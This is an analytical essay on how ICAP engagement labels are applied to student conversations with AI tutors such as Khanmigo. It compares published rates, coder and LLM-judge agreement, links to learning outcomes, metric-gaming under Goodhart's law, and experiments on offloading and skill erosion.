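Suppose Carl tries the pond puzzle with an AI tutor, and the puzzle is already on the screen. He types "help". The tutor asks how much water the anchor pushes aside while it is in the boat, and he answers the anchor's weight in water. The tutor asks the same about an anchor on the bottom, and he answers "its volume". The tutor asks which amount is greater for iron. He says the first, and the tutor confirms that the level falls. Carl then asks whether a wooden anchor would leave the level unchanged, since it would float either way. The tutor says yes, and he thanks it.

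| Carl's six messages | Weatherholtz and colleagues | Zhuang and colleagues | *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request for help | Passive | Passive | Probably no engagement |
| Three short answers | Active | Active | Active, three times |
| The question about a wooden anchor | Constructive | Constructive | Constructive |
| The thanks | Passive | Passive | Passive |
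| **Likely result** | **An Active thread** | **A Constructive thread** | **One Constructive turn in six** |

The coders would agree about the most important message, but a study of this conversation alone would report that 0% of threads, 100% of threads or 17% of turns were Constructive, depending on how the conversation was scored.

Carl could also have sent only one message, asking why sunken iron pushes aside less water than floating iron. Zhuang and colleagues' rules would label that thread Active, because he gives no reasoning of his own. Weatherholtz and colleagues' judge could well label it Constructive, because it is a targeted question about the concept. So neither scheme always gives the higher label.

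### Why the published rates can't be compared

Weatherholtz and colleagues found that 0.7% of about 211,000 tutoring threads were Constructive. Zhuang and colleagues found 14.0% of 829 coursework threads were, and in the everyday logs it was 4.9% of 491,685 user turns. The difference between the first two figures would not show that university students reason with AI twenty times as often as schoolchildren do, even if the two groups had done similar tasks.

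The tutoring figure excludes every thread in which a student reasoned once or twice but mostly followed instructions, while the coursework figure includes such threads. The coursework figure excludes another 13.3% of threads, which were labeled Interactive. Weatherholtz and colleagues have no Interactive category, so they would have labeled some of those threads Constructive. Adding the two coursework categories gives 27.3%, nearly double the published Constructive rate.

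The everyday figure uses a different denominator. The logs contain 24,227 Constructive turns in 128,569 conversations. Because some conversations have several such turns, fewer than 19% of conversations contain one. The logs also include only English conversations with at least four messages, counting the assistant's, whereas Zhuang and colleagues' threads could consist of a single student message.

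The buttons that send ready-written requests change the coursework figures even more. In 1,894 of the 2,723 threads, students sent only these requests. Zhuang and colleagues label such threads Passive by rule because the ready-written messages contain no specific academic content, and they exclude these threads from their main breakdown.

| Label | Without button-only threads | With button-only threads |
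|---|---|---|
| Passive | 310 (37.4%) | 2,204 (80.9%) |
| Active | 225 (27.1%) | 225 (8.3%) |
| Constructive | 116 (14.0%) | 116 (4.3%) |
| Interactive | 110 (13.3%) | 110 (4.0%) |
| Off-task | 68 (8.2%) | 68 (2.5%) |
| All threads | 829 | 2,723 |

The first column describes what students contribute when they write at least one message themselves, while the second describes how students use the companions overall. Readers who want to know whether such tools usually draw out students' reasoning need the second column, because the first would badly mislead them.

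Excluding the button-only threads also makes the published rates depend on interface design. If students had typed half of those 1,894 requests word for word instead of clicking a button, those threads would have stayed in the main breakdown and the Passive share would have been 71% rather than 37%, even though the students would have been thinking no less. Comparisons between platforms, or between versions of one platform, therefore need to report button-only threads separately.

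### How far coders agree

Raw agreement is a poor measure when a label is rare, because two coders who almost never use it will agree almost all the time. Most studies therefore report a statistic that corrects for chance. Cohen's kappa, for two coders, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept using the labels equally often. For example, an expert and the judge in the Khan Academy study agreed on whether a thread was Constructive in 94% of 344 cases. Chance alone would have produced 69%, so kappa is $(0.94 - 0.69)/(1 - 0.69)$, or about 0.80. Krippendorff's alpha, which Weatherholtz and colleagues report, works similarly and gives nearly the same figure here.

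| Label | Khan Academy: two experts (alpha) | Khan Academy: expert and judge (alpha) | Coursework: two people (kappa) | Coursework: judge and each person (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.76 and 0.70 |
| Active | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.66 and 0.62 |
| Constructive | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.76 and 0.79 |
| Interactive | Not used | Not used | 0.95 | 0.71 and 0.77 |

Active has the lowest agreement in every column. It also has the lowest agreement between human coders in the everyday-use study, which reports F1. This score combines the share of the first coder's uses of a label that the second coder matched with the share of the second's that the first matched. For turns about coding, F1 was 0.75 for Active, 0.88 for Passive and 0.85 for Constructive. The lower score for Active is unsurprising, since it falls between Passive and Constructive and coders can mistake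 it for either. Zhuang and colleagues report that their disagreements were mostly about where a generic request becomes a specific one and where a student's own reasoning begins.

The high figures for Interactive warrant some caution because each coder found only 10 to 12 Interactive threads among the 200 in that comparison. A few different coding decisions would have changed the result considerably.

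Weatherholtz and colleagues conclude that their judge did about as well as human experts, or slightly better, because it agreed with one expert a little more than a second expert did. But the two comparisons used different numbers of threads (344 and 107), and the team had revised the judge's instructions until its agreement with people was high enough. They don't describe a separate set of threads held back for a final test, so the reported agreement may partly reflect instructions fitted to those particular conversations.

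In the coursework study, the two people agreed with each other more than either did with the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on every label, so the study doesn't support the idea that judges now generally match experts. Zhuang and colleagues also revised their procedure until it passed fixed thresholds, and the Active label only just reached the required alpha of 0.70. However, one researcher later recoded 200 other threads without seeing the judge's labels. Kappa ranged from 0.65 to 0.83, which is better evidence because nobody had tuned the judge on those threads.

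One way to handle unclear boundaries between the modes is to add steps between them. *Measuring Cognitive Engagement in Collaborative Discourse with an Extended ICAP Framework* (Do, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies a seven-point scale to conversations between people. Groups of three undergraduates had to work out which digit each of ten letters stood for by proposing sums and guessing values.

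| Level | Mode | What the speaker does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passive | Says nothing |
| 2 | Between Passive and Active | Gives a minimal response, such as "uh-huh" |
| 3 | Active | Agrees, repeats something or asks for a simple clarification |
| 4 | Between Active and Constructive | Asks "how" or "why", or offers something new without developed reasoning |
| 5 | Constructive | Suggests a sum or guess with reasoning, or explains the situation |
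| 6 | Between Constructive and Interactive | Takes part in a two-turn exchange between constructive speakers |
| 7 | Interactive | Takes part in an exchange of three or more such turns |

Two trained coders agreed almost perfectly by the end, with a weighted kappa of 0.998, a measure that counts disagreements between neighbouring levels much less than those between distant levels. They had discussed their disagreements after every two videos, so the figure partly reflects how well two people can learn to code alike. The largest group of disagreements, 24%, was between levels 4 and 5, and another 16% was between levels 3 and 4. The extra level described the boundary between Active and Constructive in more detail but did not make it easy to identify.

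The language models did much worse. With the rules and some coded examples, GPT-5.2 reached a weighted kappa of about 0.63 with the labels the human coders had agreed on. Giving it the more detailed rules that the coders had developed from experience made hardly any difference. Some of the gap may be because the coders watched video while the models had only transcripts. GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o agreed with each other far more, at 0.85 to 0.88. A researcher who checks one LLM judge against another could therefore find high agreement even though both differ from human coders in the same way.

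Do and colleagues did not test the scale on chatbots, and its top two levels, 6 and 7, would not transfer easily. An assistant supplies content in nearly every reply, so it would almost always count as a constructive speaker. Those levels would then measure little more than how many turns in a row the user had contributed an idea. The rule on guesses would also need to be reconsidered, because a random guess can count as Constructive under the revised rules, whereas Weatherholtz and colleagues list guessing as a sign of Passive engagement.

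### Checking the labels on the full log

Good agreement on a sample doesn't guarantee good labels on the full log, as Khan Academy's own figures show. In the comparison of 344 threads, the expert labeled 72 Constructive, and the judge missed 16 of them. The judge also labeled 6 of the other 272 threads Constructive, a false-positive rate of 2.2%.

Let $p$ be the true share of Constructive threads in a log, $s$ the share of those that the judge catches, and $f$ its false-positive rate. The share that it labels Constructive is

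$$L = p\,s + (1 - p)\,f.$$

In the sample, $s$ is 0.78 and $f$ is 0.022. At those rates, the judge would label 2.2% of threads Constructive even if none were, but in the field it labeled only 0.7% Constructive. Solving the equation for $p$ gives a true share of about minus 2%, which is impossible, so the sample's error rates can't apply in the field.

The human-coded sample was probably harder to label than threads from the field. Weatherholtz and colleagues chose the first threads for human coding to cover a wide range of behaviour, and about a fifth of the 344 were Constructive. Field threads are overwhelmingly Passive, and many consist of one-word messages that no judge is likely to mistake for reasoning. The judge's false-positive rate in the field must be below roughly 0.7%. That is low, but we still don't know how many of its Constructive labels are right.

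The judge labelled about 1,500 field threads Constructive. If it wrongly gives that label to one in every thousand threads that aren't Constructive, about 210 of the 1,500 are mistakes. At one in three hundred, about 700 are, or nearly half. Both error rates are compatible with the published total. The sample figure of 90% correct (56 of 62) doesn't show which rate is right, because the label was about thirty times as common in the sample as in the field.

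Missed threads could matter just as much. The judge labelled about 45,600 field threads Active, and if only 2% of those were actually Constructive, it missed about 900. The rate of Constructive labels varied from 0.5% to 5.0% across the six school districts. Students in the districts with higher rates may have reasoned more, or their threads may have contained more of whatever leads the judge to mislabel them.

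Researchers could answer these questions with fairly little effort by auditing the labels. They would draw threads at random from each label in the field data and have people code them without seeing the judge's decision. Two hundred threads labelled Constructive would be enough to estimate the share labelled correctly to within about seven percentage points. Finding the Constructive threads that the judge missed would take a larger sample, because they are scattered among the many threads given other labels.

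Zhuang and colleagues did part of this. They recoded 200 threads blind. They also reviewed the 262 threads on which the judge had reported less than 90% confidence, and changed 35 labels, mostly between Active and Constructive. This review could correct only mistakes below that confidence threshold. The blind recoding could also catch mistakes above it, but if the 200 threads were typical of the whole log, only about nine of them were Constructive.

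The audit in *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* tests the rare Constructive label much better, because the judge had given that label to half of the 600 turns audited. People confirmed 289 of those 300. They also reclassified 38 of the other 300 turns as Constructive, including 18 of the 120 labelled Active and 10 of the 90 labelled as showing no engagement. Automatic rules that moved brief or generic follow-ups to a lower label after the judge had finished may partly explain these reclassifications.

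The labels originally given to those 38 turns cover 95% of the full log. If people reclassified turns with those labels at the same rates across the full log, the true Constructive rate would be about three times the published 4.9%. The audit can't establish that figure because it took 100 turns from each of six groups of conversations, even though the largest group has over twenty times as many turns as the smallest. But it does suggest that the judge misses reasoning more often than it finds reasoning that isn't there, and that 4.9% is probably too low.

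## Whether the labels predict learning with an AI tutor

Even accurate labels would be of little use if students learned as much from Passive conversations as from Constructive ones. Khan Academy can check this because its students use the tutor and do their maths exercises on the same platform. After a conversation about one question, a student often goes on to another question on the same skill, and the platform records whether she gets it right.

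Weatherholtz and colleagues, who all work at Khan Academy, found that students did better on that next question after Active and Constructive conversations than after Passive ones. It is much less certain that the conversations caused this difference.

### Comparing each student with herself

The data cover 9,129 students in six US school districts who used Khanmigo for maths between August 2024 and the start of March 2025. They attempted nearly nine million questions and used the tutor on about 211,000 of them, or 2.4%. The researchers kept only conversations of several turns in which the student had attempted the same skill before and afterwards. To compare the same student in different modes, they also required each student to have conversations in at least two of the three modes. This left 2,168 students, and a smaller panel contains the 191 of them who had all three.

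| Larger panel | Passive | Active | Constructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 23,278 | 10,548 | 503 |
| Students with at least one | 2,116 | 2,158 | 253 |
| Previous question right | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Next question right | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Tutor gave away the answer | 18% | 11% | 7% |
| Tutor also used on the next question | 61% | 61% | 57% |

Students got the next question right 12 percentage points more often after Constructive conversations than after Passive ones. But the students in Constructive conversations had already done 10 points better on the question before the conversation, so the raw gap mostly reflects differences in the students and the topics they discussed.

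To remove such differences, Weatherholtz and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which in simplified form is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_{\text{mode}} + \alpha_{\text{student}} + \alpha_{\text{skill}} + \alpha_{\text{context}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of getting the next question right, and $\beta_{\text{mode}}$ is the difference associated with an Active or Constructive conversation compared with a Passive one. The $\alpha$ terms adjust for everything else the researchers could measure.

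| Adjustment | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Student | Anything stable about the person, such as general ability, background and usual motivation |
| Skill | The fact that some skills are harder than others |
| Mastery of the skill beforehand, and whether the previous answer was right | Some of the difference between a student who nearly understands and one who is lost |
| Tutor use on the previous and next questions | Some of the difference between answers with and without help |
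| Length of the conversation | The chance that longer conversations, in any mode, go with better answers |

In the larger panel, $\beta$ was 0.27 for Active and 0.61 for Constructive. For a student with a 69% chance after a Passive conversation, these values correspond to a chance of about 74% after an Active one and 80% after a Constructive one. Weatherholtz and colleagues report slightly smaller average differences of 4 to 5 percentage points for Active and about 10 for Constructive.

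The Constructive figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 1.01, or a gain of 4 to 17 points for the same student. The difference between Constructive and Active was not statistically significant, so the study supports ranking both above Passive but not ranking Constructive above Active.

The estimates were similar in the smaller panel (0.20 and 0.72), but with all the adjustments both intervals included zero, which is unsurprising with only 375 Constructive conversations. The larger panel adds little independent support on this point because only 62 of its additional students had a Constructive conversation.

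### What else could explain the gap

Nobody assigned students to a mode. Comparing a student with herself controls for her usual motivation but not for differences between her good and bad days. On a day when Ines has slept well and likes the topic, she may explain her thinking to the tutor and also concentrate on the next question. Her explanation could then predict the right answer without contributing to it.

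Prior knowledge could do the same. A student who already half understands a step can explain it more easily, as the scores on the previous question suggest. The model adjusts for that question and for a coarse measure of mastery. In the larger panel, these two adjustments lowered the Constructive estimate from 0.65 to 0.57, and the final estimate, which also adjusts for conversation length, was 0.61. The modest drop counts in the study's favour, but one earlier answer is weak evidence of what a student knows, because she may have guessed it or had help from the tutor.

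The tutor gave away the answer in 18% of Passive conversations but only 7% of Constructive ones, and the model does not adjust for this difference. Passive students may have learned less because they contributed little or because the tutor did the problem for them. These explanations are hard to separate, since students who ask for answers are more likely to get them.

The most serious problem is that students used the tutor again on about two thirds of the next questions in the smaller panel and 61% in the larger one. A right answer on those questions may show only that the student was good at getting help both times. Weatherholtz and colleagues acknowledge that later tutor use could explain some or all of the apparent transfer. They wanted to analyze only the questions students answered without the tutor, but there were too few.

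Adjusting for later tutor use doesn't fully solve this. A student who learned a lot may not need the tutor next time, so her decision to work alone is partly a result of the conversation. Adjusting for that decision can hide some of the conversation's benefit, but not adjusting would credit the student with work the tutor did.

An experiment can avoid many of these problems by assigning the kind of help each person gets. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), 400 adults practised setting up constraint equations. After each attempt, depending on their group, they received the correct answer, a generic explanation, an explanation of their particular error written by a language model, or a Socratic dialogue in which the model guided them towards the answer. The dialogue group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on similar test questions than those who read either kind of explanation.

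That result fits ICAP, since answering a tutor's questions demands more than reading does. But the dialogue also gave people extra practice and feedback. The experiment controlled what help people received but not how they responded to it, and someone can answer every Socratic question with a guess. It is therefore stronger evidence that this kind of tutoring works than that ICAP labels would identify who learned from it.

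### The Tennessee trial

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), the largest randomised trial of Khanmigo, tested access to the tutor in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years. Students behind in maths already attended small-group remedial sessions for 25 to 40 minutes a day. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, which is meant to coach students without giving them answers. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and practice software without conversational AI.

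The programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year. The gain was 0.02 in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.08 in the second, when students practised more. The difference between the two years was not statistically significant. These averages include students who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. The implied gain for a student who took part throughout the second year was 0.14.

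These gains are useful for a licence that costs about $15 per student per year, but Khanmigo may have contributed little to them. Each hour of practice in the trial produced a gain of about 0.007 standard deviations. An earlier study of Khan Academy practice without the AI tutor had estimated 0.005 on average, and 0.009 in the classrooms that were best at turning practice into mastered skills. *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) therefore reported no extra benefit from the AI. That reading is fair but indirect, because no grade in the trial used Khan Academy without Khanmigo.

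Students didn't write to Khanmigo much. In the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 students to about 100,000 exercise sessions. Although 96% of the students wrote to Khanmigo at least once, the median student did so on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Khanmigo began opening by default in January 2026, but this didn't detectably change how often students wrote to it.

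| What students sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Bare answers to Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| Mathematical questions or steps of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal replies such as "idk", or requests for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task messages, such as requests for jokes | 9.3% |

The bare answers are hard to interpret. Oreopoulos and Low point out that a short reply may reflect minimal effort, or may be the expected response to a short question. For example, most students will answer "What is 30 times 40?" with just a number.

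The trial therefore shows that students can have a tutor one click away, in compulsory sessions with a teacher present, and still do little reasoning in conversation with it. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* similarly reports that, across the platform, only around 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it.

The trial does not test ICAP's order, because the researchers randomised access to a whole programme, and both the Passive and the Constructive students were in the grades that received it. Even if Constructive conversations helped students learn a great deal, the trial could have found almost no effect because those conversations were so rare.

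Within the treated grades, Oreopoulos and Low found that students who had more conversations with Khanmigo scored slightly higher, but this association disappeared when they controlled for how many skills the students had mastered. This is weak evidence against the tutor, because if conversations help students master skills faster, controlling for mastery removes that benefit from the estimate. The number of conversations also doesn't show whether a student typed "idk" or gave a careful explanation.

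A companion experiment shows why success on the next question is a limited measure of learning. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 students in the same district to use a maths practice program with or without an AI tutor. After a mistake, students with the tutor were more likely to get their next attempt right. On a test a week later, the clearest gain was about three percentage points on one practised topic, among students who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. That gain was only marginally significant. The three-in-a-row rule made students 29 percentage points more likely to reach three in a row during practice, but did not by itself clearly improve their later scores.

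### Khan Academy's tests of its own tutor

Khan Academy now runs experiments that come closer to answering the question, because they record both the ICAP label and an unaided answer. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisation randomly assigns conversations to the current version of Khanmigo or a modified one, usually for a week or two, then compares the versions on two main measures.

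Next-item correctness is how often students who attempt the next question in the exercise without Khanmigo get it right. This fixes the biggest weakness of the 2025 study. An LLM judge based on that study's rules rates cognitive engagement, which Khan Academy's public account of the tests defines as whether the student's engagement was at least Active.

In the 2024–25 data, fewer than 1% of conversations were Constructive and about 22% were Active, so nearly any change in this measure will come from shifts between Passive and Active. A tutor can improve its score by getting more students to answer simple questions, even if no more students explain anything.

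The table shows the results of seven tests. The last row comes from Khan Academy's public account and the others from Udeshi and colleagues, who list only the changes they consider statistically significant. "None reported" therefore means they did not detect a change, though there may have been one.

| Change to Khanmigo | Cognitive engagement | Next-item correctness | Giving away the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
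| Less guidance from a hidden program that checks the maths | Down 18.1% (±7.5) | None reported | Down 85.5% |
| A newer model for that program | Up 19.3% (±12.1) | Up 3.4% (±3.4) | None reported |
| A newer model for the tutor's own replies | None reported | None reported | Down 96.7% |
| Information on the student's mastery of the current skill | None reported | None reported | Down 55.2% |
| Information on prerequisite skills, with a worked example to review | None reported | Up 2.7% (±2.5) | None reported |
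| A summary of the student's recent attempts | None reported | Up 3.4% (±3.8) | None reported |
| The past day's conversations about the same skill | Up 5.1% | None reported | None reported |

Engagement and next-item correctness rose together in only one of these tests. Two other changes improved next-item correctness without a detectable change in engagement, although the margin of error for one of those gains includes zero. In one of the two, the tutor showed a worked example before the main problem. Reading an example is a Passive step, so it could plausibly help students without raising their engagement label.

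The first row casts the most doubt on the label. Khanmigo almost stopped giving away answers, which most teachers would consider an improvement, but engagement fell by 18%. Udeshi and colleagues think this happened because students who no longer got the answer kept asking for it, which the judge labels as Passive. If so, the drop reflects students' frustration with a stricter tutor. Khan Academy's public account of what appears to be the same test reports a 50% drop in giveaways and doesn't mention the drop in engagement.

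Engagement and learning could still be related despite the results in the table. If the percentages are relative changes, as they seem to be, a 19% rise from the 2024–25 level would mean that about four more conversations in every hundred were at least Active. If each of those students then gained the 4 to 5 percentage points that Weatherholtz and colleagues estimated, next-item correctness would rise by only 0.2 points overall. None of these tests could detect so small a change, and an 18% fall in engagement would be equally hard to detect in students' answers.

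By the same arithmetic, engagement probably doesn't explain the learning gain in the one test where both measures rose. From a baseline of about 70%, a 3.4% gain is about 2.4 percentage points, more than ten times what the extra Active conversations would produce. The newer model probably helped in other ways, such as checking the maths better, or the true gain was much smaller than estimated.

Next-item correctness can also mislead because it counts only students who try the next question without the tutor. Suppose 60 students do so and 42 get it right, which is 70%. If a new version of Khanmigo is pleasant enough that two of the students who would have got it wrong ask for help again, the score becomes 42 out of 58, or 72.4%. That is a relative gain of 3.4%, though nobody has learned anything more. There is no evidence that this happened, but the gains in the table are small enough that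 it could matter. Khan Academy could check by reporting how many students in each version tried the next question alone.

Most of these tests also assign conversations rather than students to a version, so the same student may use the old version on Monday and the new one on Tuesday. This design compares immediate effects efficiently, but it can't show whether a student who uses the better version for a year ends up knowing more.

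Udeshi and colleagues report that more than 40 experiments over five months together improved next-item correctness by 10% and engagement by 14%. These gains came largely from separate changes, so they aren't evidence that one produced the other. The researchers also noticed that both measures rose over Thanksgiving and Christmas, when teachers no longer require students to use the platform. They attribute this to the remaining students being more motivated. If so, motivation can raise both measures with no change to the tutor, which is also the worry about the 2025 study.

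### What happens when the label becomes the target

Using a label to change conversations is riskier for developers than using it to study them. *What I Learned from Khan Academy About A/B Testing AI*, published by GrowthBook, which makes the testing software, reports on a talk by Kelli Hill, Khan Academy's head of data. She described making very small changes, sometimes to a single sentence of the tutor's instructions, and measuring whether cognitive engagement changed. Repeating this many times will select whatever wording raises measured engagement, whether or not it helps students learn.

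Suppose a developer tunes an assistant this way and Carl asks it about the pond. Like the old version, it tells him that the level falls because an anchor on the bottom pushes aside only its own volume, but it then asks him to put this in his own words before they continue. Carl swaps the two halves of the sentence and sends it back, which leaves him no better prepared for the ice cube with the pebble in it. His label still rises from Passive to at least Active, and a judge that gives too much credit to a full sentence containing "because" might label him Constructive.

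The label could have predicted learning well before the tuning and poorly afterwards. In the 2024–25 data, a student who explained her reasoning was unusual, and was perhaps interested in the problem or close to understanding it. Once the assistant demands an explanation from everyone, explaining no longer distinguishes her from Carl. A measure tends to lose its value once people start aiming at it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

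The judge's error rates may also differ between versions of the tutor. Udeshi and colleagues correct their results for the judge's known error rates, but the correction assumes that those rates are the same for both versions. A version that draws out longer answers could also draw out more answers that only look thoughtful. Students also adapt. Whenever Khan Academy made it harder to get answers out of Khanmigo, students soon found new ways, and some of the improvement disappeared.

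This is no reason for tutors to stop asking for explanations. Some of the experiments behind ICAP asked students to explain, and the students learned more. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, writes in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that the redesigned tutor now prompts students to explain how they arrived at an answer. These prompts may well help students, but they will probably raise the engagement label either way, so a higher label can't be used as evidence that they worked.

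A prompted explanation can be ambiguous. In one exchange that Oreopoulos and Low paraphrase, a student correctly gives an angle as 60 degrees, and Khanmigo asks how she worked it out. She replies that the angle is less than 90 and all the other options are more than 90, so it had to be 60. Oreopoulos and Low put this reply in their category for reasoning and questions. She did reason, but by eliminating options from a multiple-choice list, and she might not have been able to find the angle without the list.

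Another risk is that a tutor trained to raise a score with simulated students may not do better with real ones. In a Dutch experiment reported in *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) trained a system to choose among 20 sets of tutoring instructions to raise an LLM judge's score, which was based on 14 features of the dialogue, such as scaffolding and student understanding. With simulated students, the system scored 0.69, against 0.65 for the instructions already in use. With 359 real secondary-school students, the scores were practically equal (0.565 and 0.569), and the system did not significantly increase how often students went on to do exercises. The score still predicted something useful, since conversations that led to exercises had higher scores on average.

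An alternative is to tune a tutor on what students can do afterwards. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) did this with a language model as the simulated student. After each dialogue, the student attempted a new version of the problem and could see its own messages but not the tutor's. The tutor's reward depended on how much the student improved, so announcing the answer did not increase it.

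Without a separate rule against giving the answer, the tutor still gave it in 61% of dialogues, and the simulated student improved just as much. The reward no longer favored giving the answer but didn't penalize it either, so training did not remove the behavior. With the rule, the tutor asked the student to justify a step more than twice as often, although the reward did not explicitly include justification. It also stopped reducing its help over time, because doing so benefits the student only later, and the reward depended on a single problem.

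A simulated student provides only limited evidence about how people learn. It remembers only the text it wrote during the lesson, so a tutor can teach it only by getting it to write more useful reasoning. People can also learn from what they read, and they can forget what they wrote. But the experiment shows that researchers also need to choose the outcome measure carefully, because a single question right after a conversation comes too soon to reward a tutor for teaching students to manage without it.

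Khan Academy partly protects itself by tracking both measures and making next-item correctness the main one for its exercises. But students can also bring their own problems, including essays and other humanities work, to a feature called Tutor Me, where the platform has no next question to set them. Cognitive engagement is the main measure for that feature, even though this is where Khan Academy is least able to check whether a higher label goes with more learning.

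## Whether the labels detect offloading, over-reliance and loss of skill

As with Khan Academy's Tutor Me, nobody gives the user of a general chat assistant another question to answer alone when a conversation ends. Offloading, over-reliance and skill erosion each take different information to detect, so someone who has only the transcript can't assume that a Passive label means harm or that a Constructive one means there is none.

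| To detect | A researcher needs to know | What an ICAP label records |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive offloading | Which parts of the task the assistant did | What the user added, but not what the assistant did for her |
| Over-reliance | Whether the assistant was right, and whether the user accepted its output | Neither |
| Skill erosion | How well the user performs unaided, and how well she would have performed had she never used the assistant | Neither |

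Suppose Carl asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula that adds up his unpaid invoices. Most coders would label his request Active, because it is specific but contains no reasoning. He has offloaded the writing of the formula, and he would get the same label if he had also let the assistant decide which invoices to count. He has over-relied only if the formula is wrong and he uses it, and his skill has eroded only if writing the formula himself would have left him better at formulas than he is now.

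Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, gives these quantities separate symbols: $A$ is the parts of the mental work the user does, such as planning, generating, checking and correcting; $Y$ is the immediate output; and $K_0$ and $K_1$ are what the user can do unaided before and after a period of use. A chat log shows much of $Y$, and a usage label is at best a noisy sign of $A$, but neither reveals $K_0$ or $K_1$. Measuring erosion means comparing a person's $K_1$ after using the assistant with what it would have been without it, and researchers can observe only one of these. They therefore estimate the difference by randomly assigning people to work with or without the assistant, then testing everyone unaided.

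### What happens when researchers take the assistant away

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, pupils heard a lesson, practised, and then took an exam on similar problems with no help. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, and a third with a version that gave hints instead of answers. Compared with the textbook group, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower in the exam, while those with the hint version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam.

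Dolan (2026) reports in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that most pupils with the ordinary chatbot simply asked for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time. Pupils who copied wrong answers were over-relying, and all who copied missed the practice. The experiment can't separate over-reliance from missed practice as causes of the harm to learning, because the version that gave hints also had the correct solutions built in. Asking the pupils wouldn't have helped either, because those with the ordinary chatbot felt they had learned as much as everyone else.

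Wrong answers can't be the whole explanation, though. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials with 1,222 adults recruited online. In the two trials on fractions, they gave the assistant the correct solution to every problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy a correct reply. After a set of practice problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

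| Trial | Solved alone, after using the assistant | Solved alone, control group | Skipped, after using the assistant | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 16-point gap in the first trial is probably an overestimate. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but kept weak participants who had got their answers from the assistant. In the second trial they screened everyone with an unaided test first, and the gap was six points.

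In all three trials, skipped problems account for about half of the gap, and wrong answers account for the rest. Some participants may have been less willing to try rather than less able. Their pay didn't depend on correct answers, and the test came within minutes, so we don't know whether they would have done better the next day with something at stake.

Programmers who are learning something new show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior software engineers build two features with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Some had an assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the others coded by hand. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance. On a quiz immediately afterwards, without AI, they averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest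 gap on questions about finding faults in code. Anthropic suggests in its summary of the experiment that the engineers without AI ran into more errors and learned from fixing them. The engineers with the assistant acquired less of a new skill rather than losing one they already had, which counts as erosion under the wider definition.

The choice of test affects what such results mean. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who programmed without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code right after the session, compared with 48% of those who used AI. This is weak evidence about programming ability, because people seldom remember code they didn't write, and programming doesn't require remembering lines of one's own code. The students without AI also did better on the whole quiz, but they had spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks.

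Other experiments found no loss. In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) had 117 university students read about the future of education, write an essay and then spend an hour revising it. For the revision, each group had ChatGPT, a human writing expert, automated writing checks or no extra help. The ChatGPT group's essays improved about two points more than the other groups', but the four groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned about the topic or in how well they applied that knowledge to healthcare.

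The "laziness" in the title refers to a habit of consulting ChatGPT instead of managing one's own work. Students with ChatGPT kept moving between it and their drafts, while students with no help more often returned to the reading and the instructions. But the ChatGPT group didn't plan or monitor their work measurably less often than the students with no help, so the evidence for laziness is weak. The experiment also can't show whether the better essays reflected improved writing skill, because students didn't write a second essay without help.

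In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 63.5% on an unaided test immediately afterwards, compared with 56.3% for the others. A week later, the scores were 53.9% and 50.0%. The students also wrote a second essay without AI. Graders rated the AI group's second essays 0.24 standard deviations higher, but the difference was only marginally significant.

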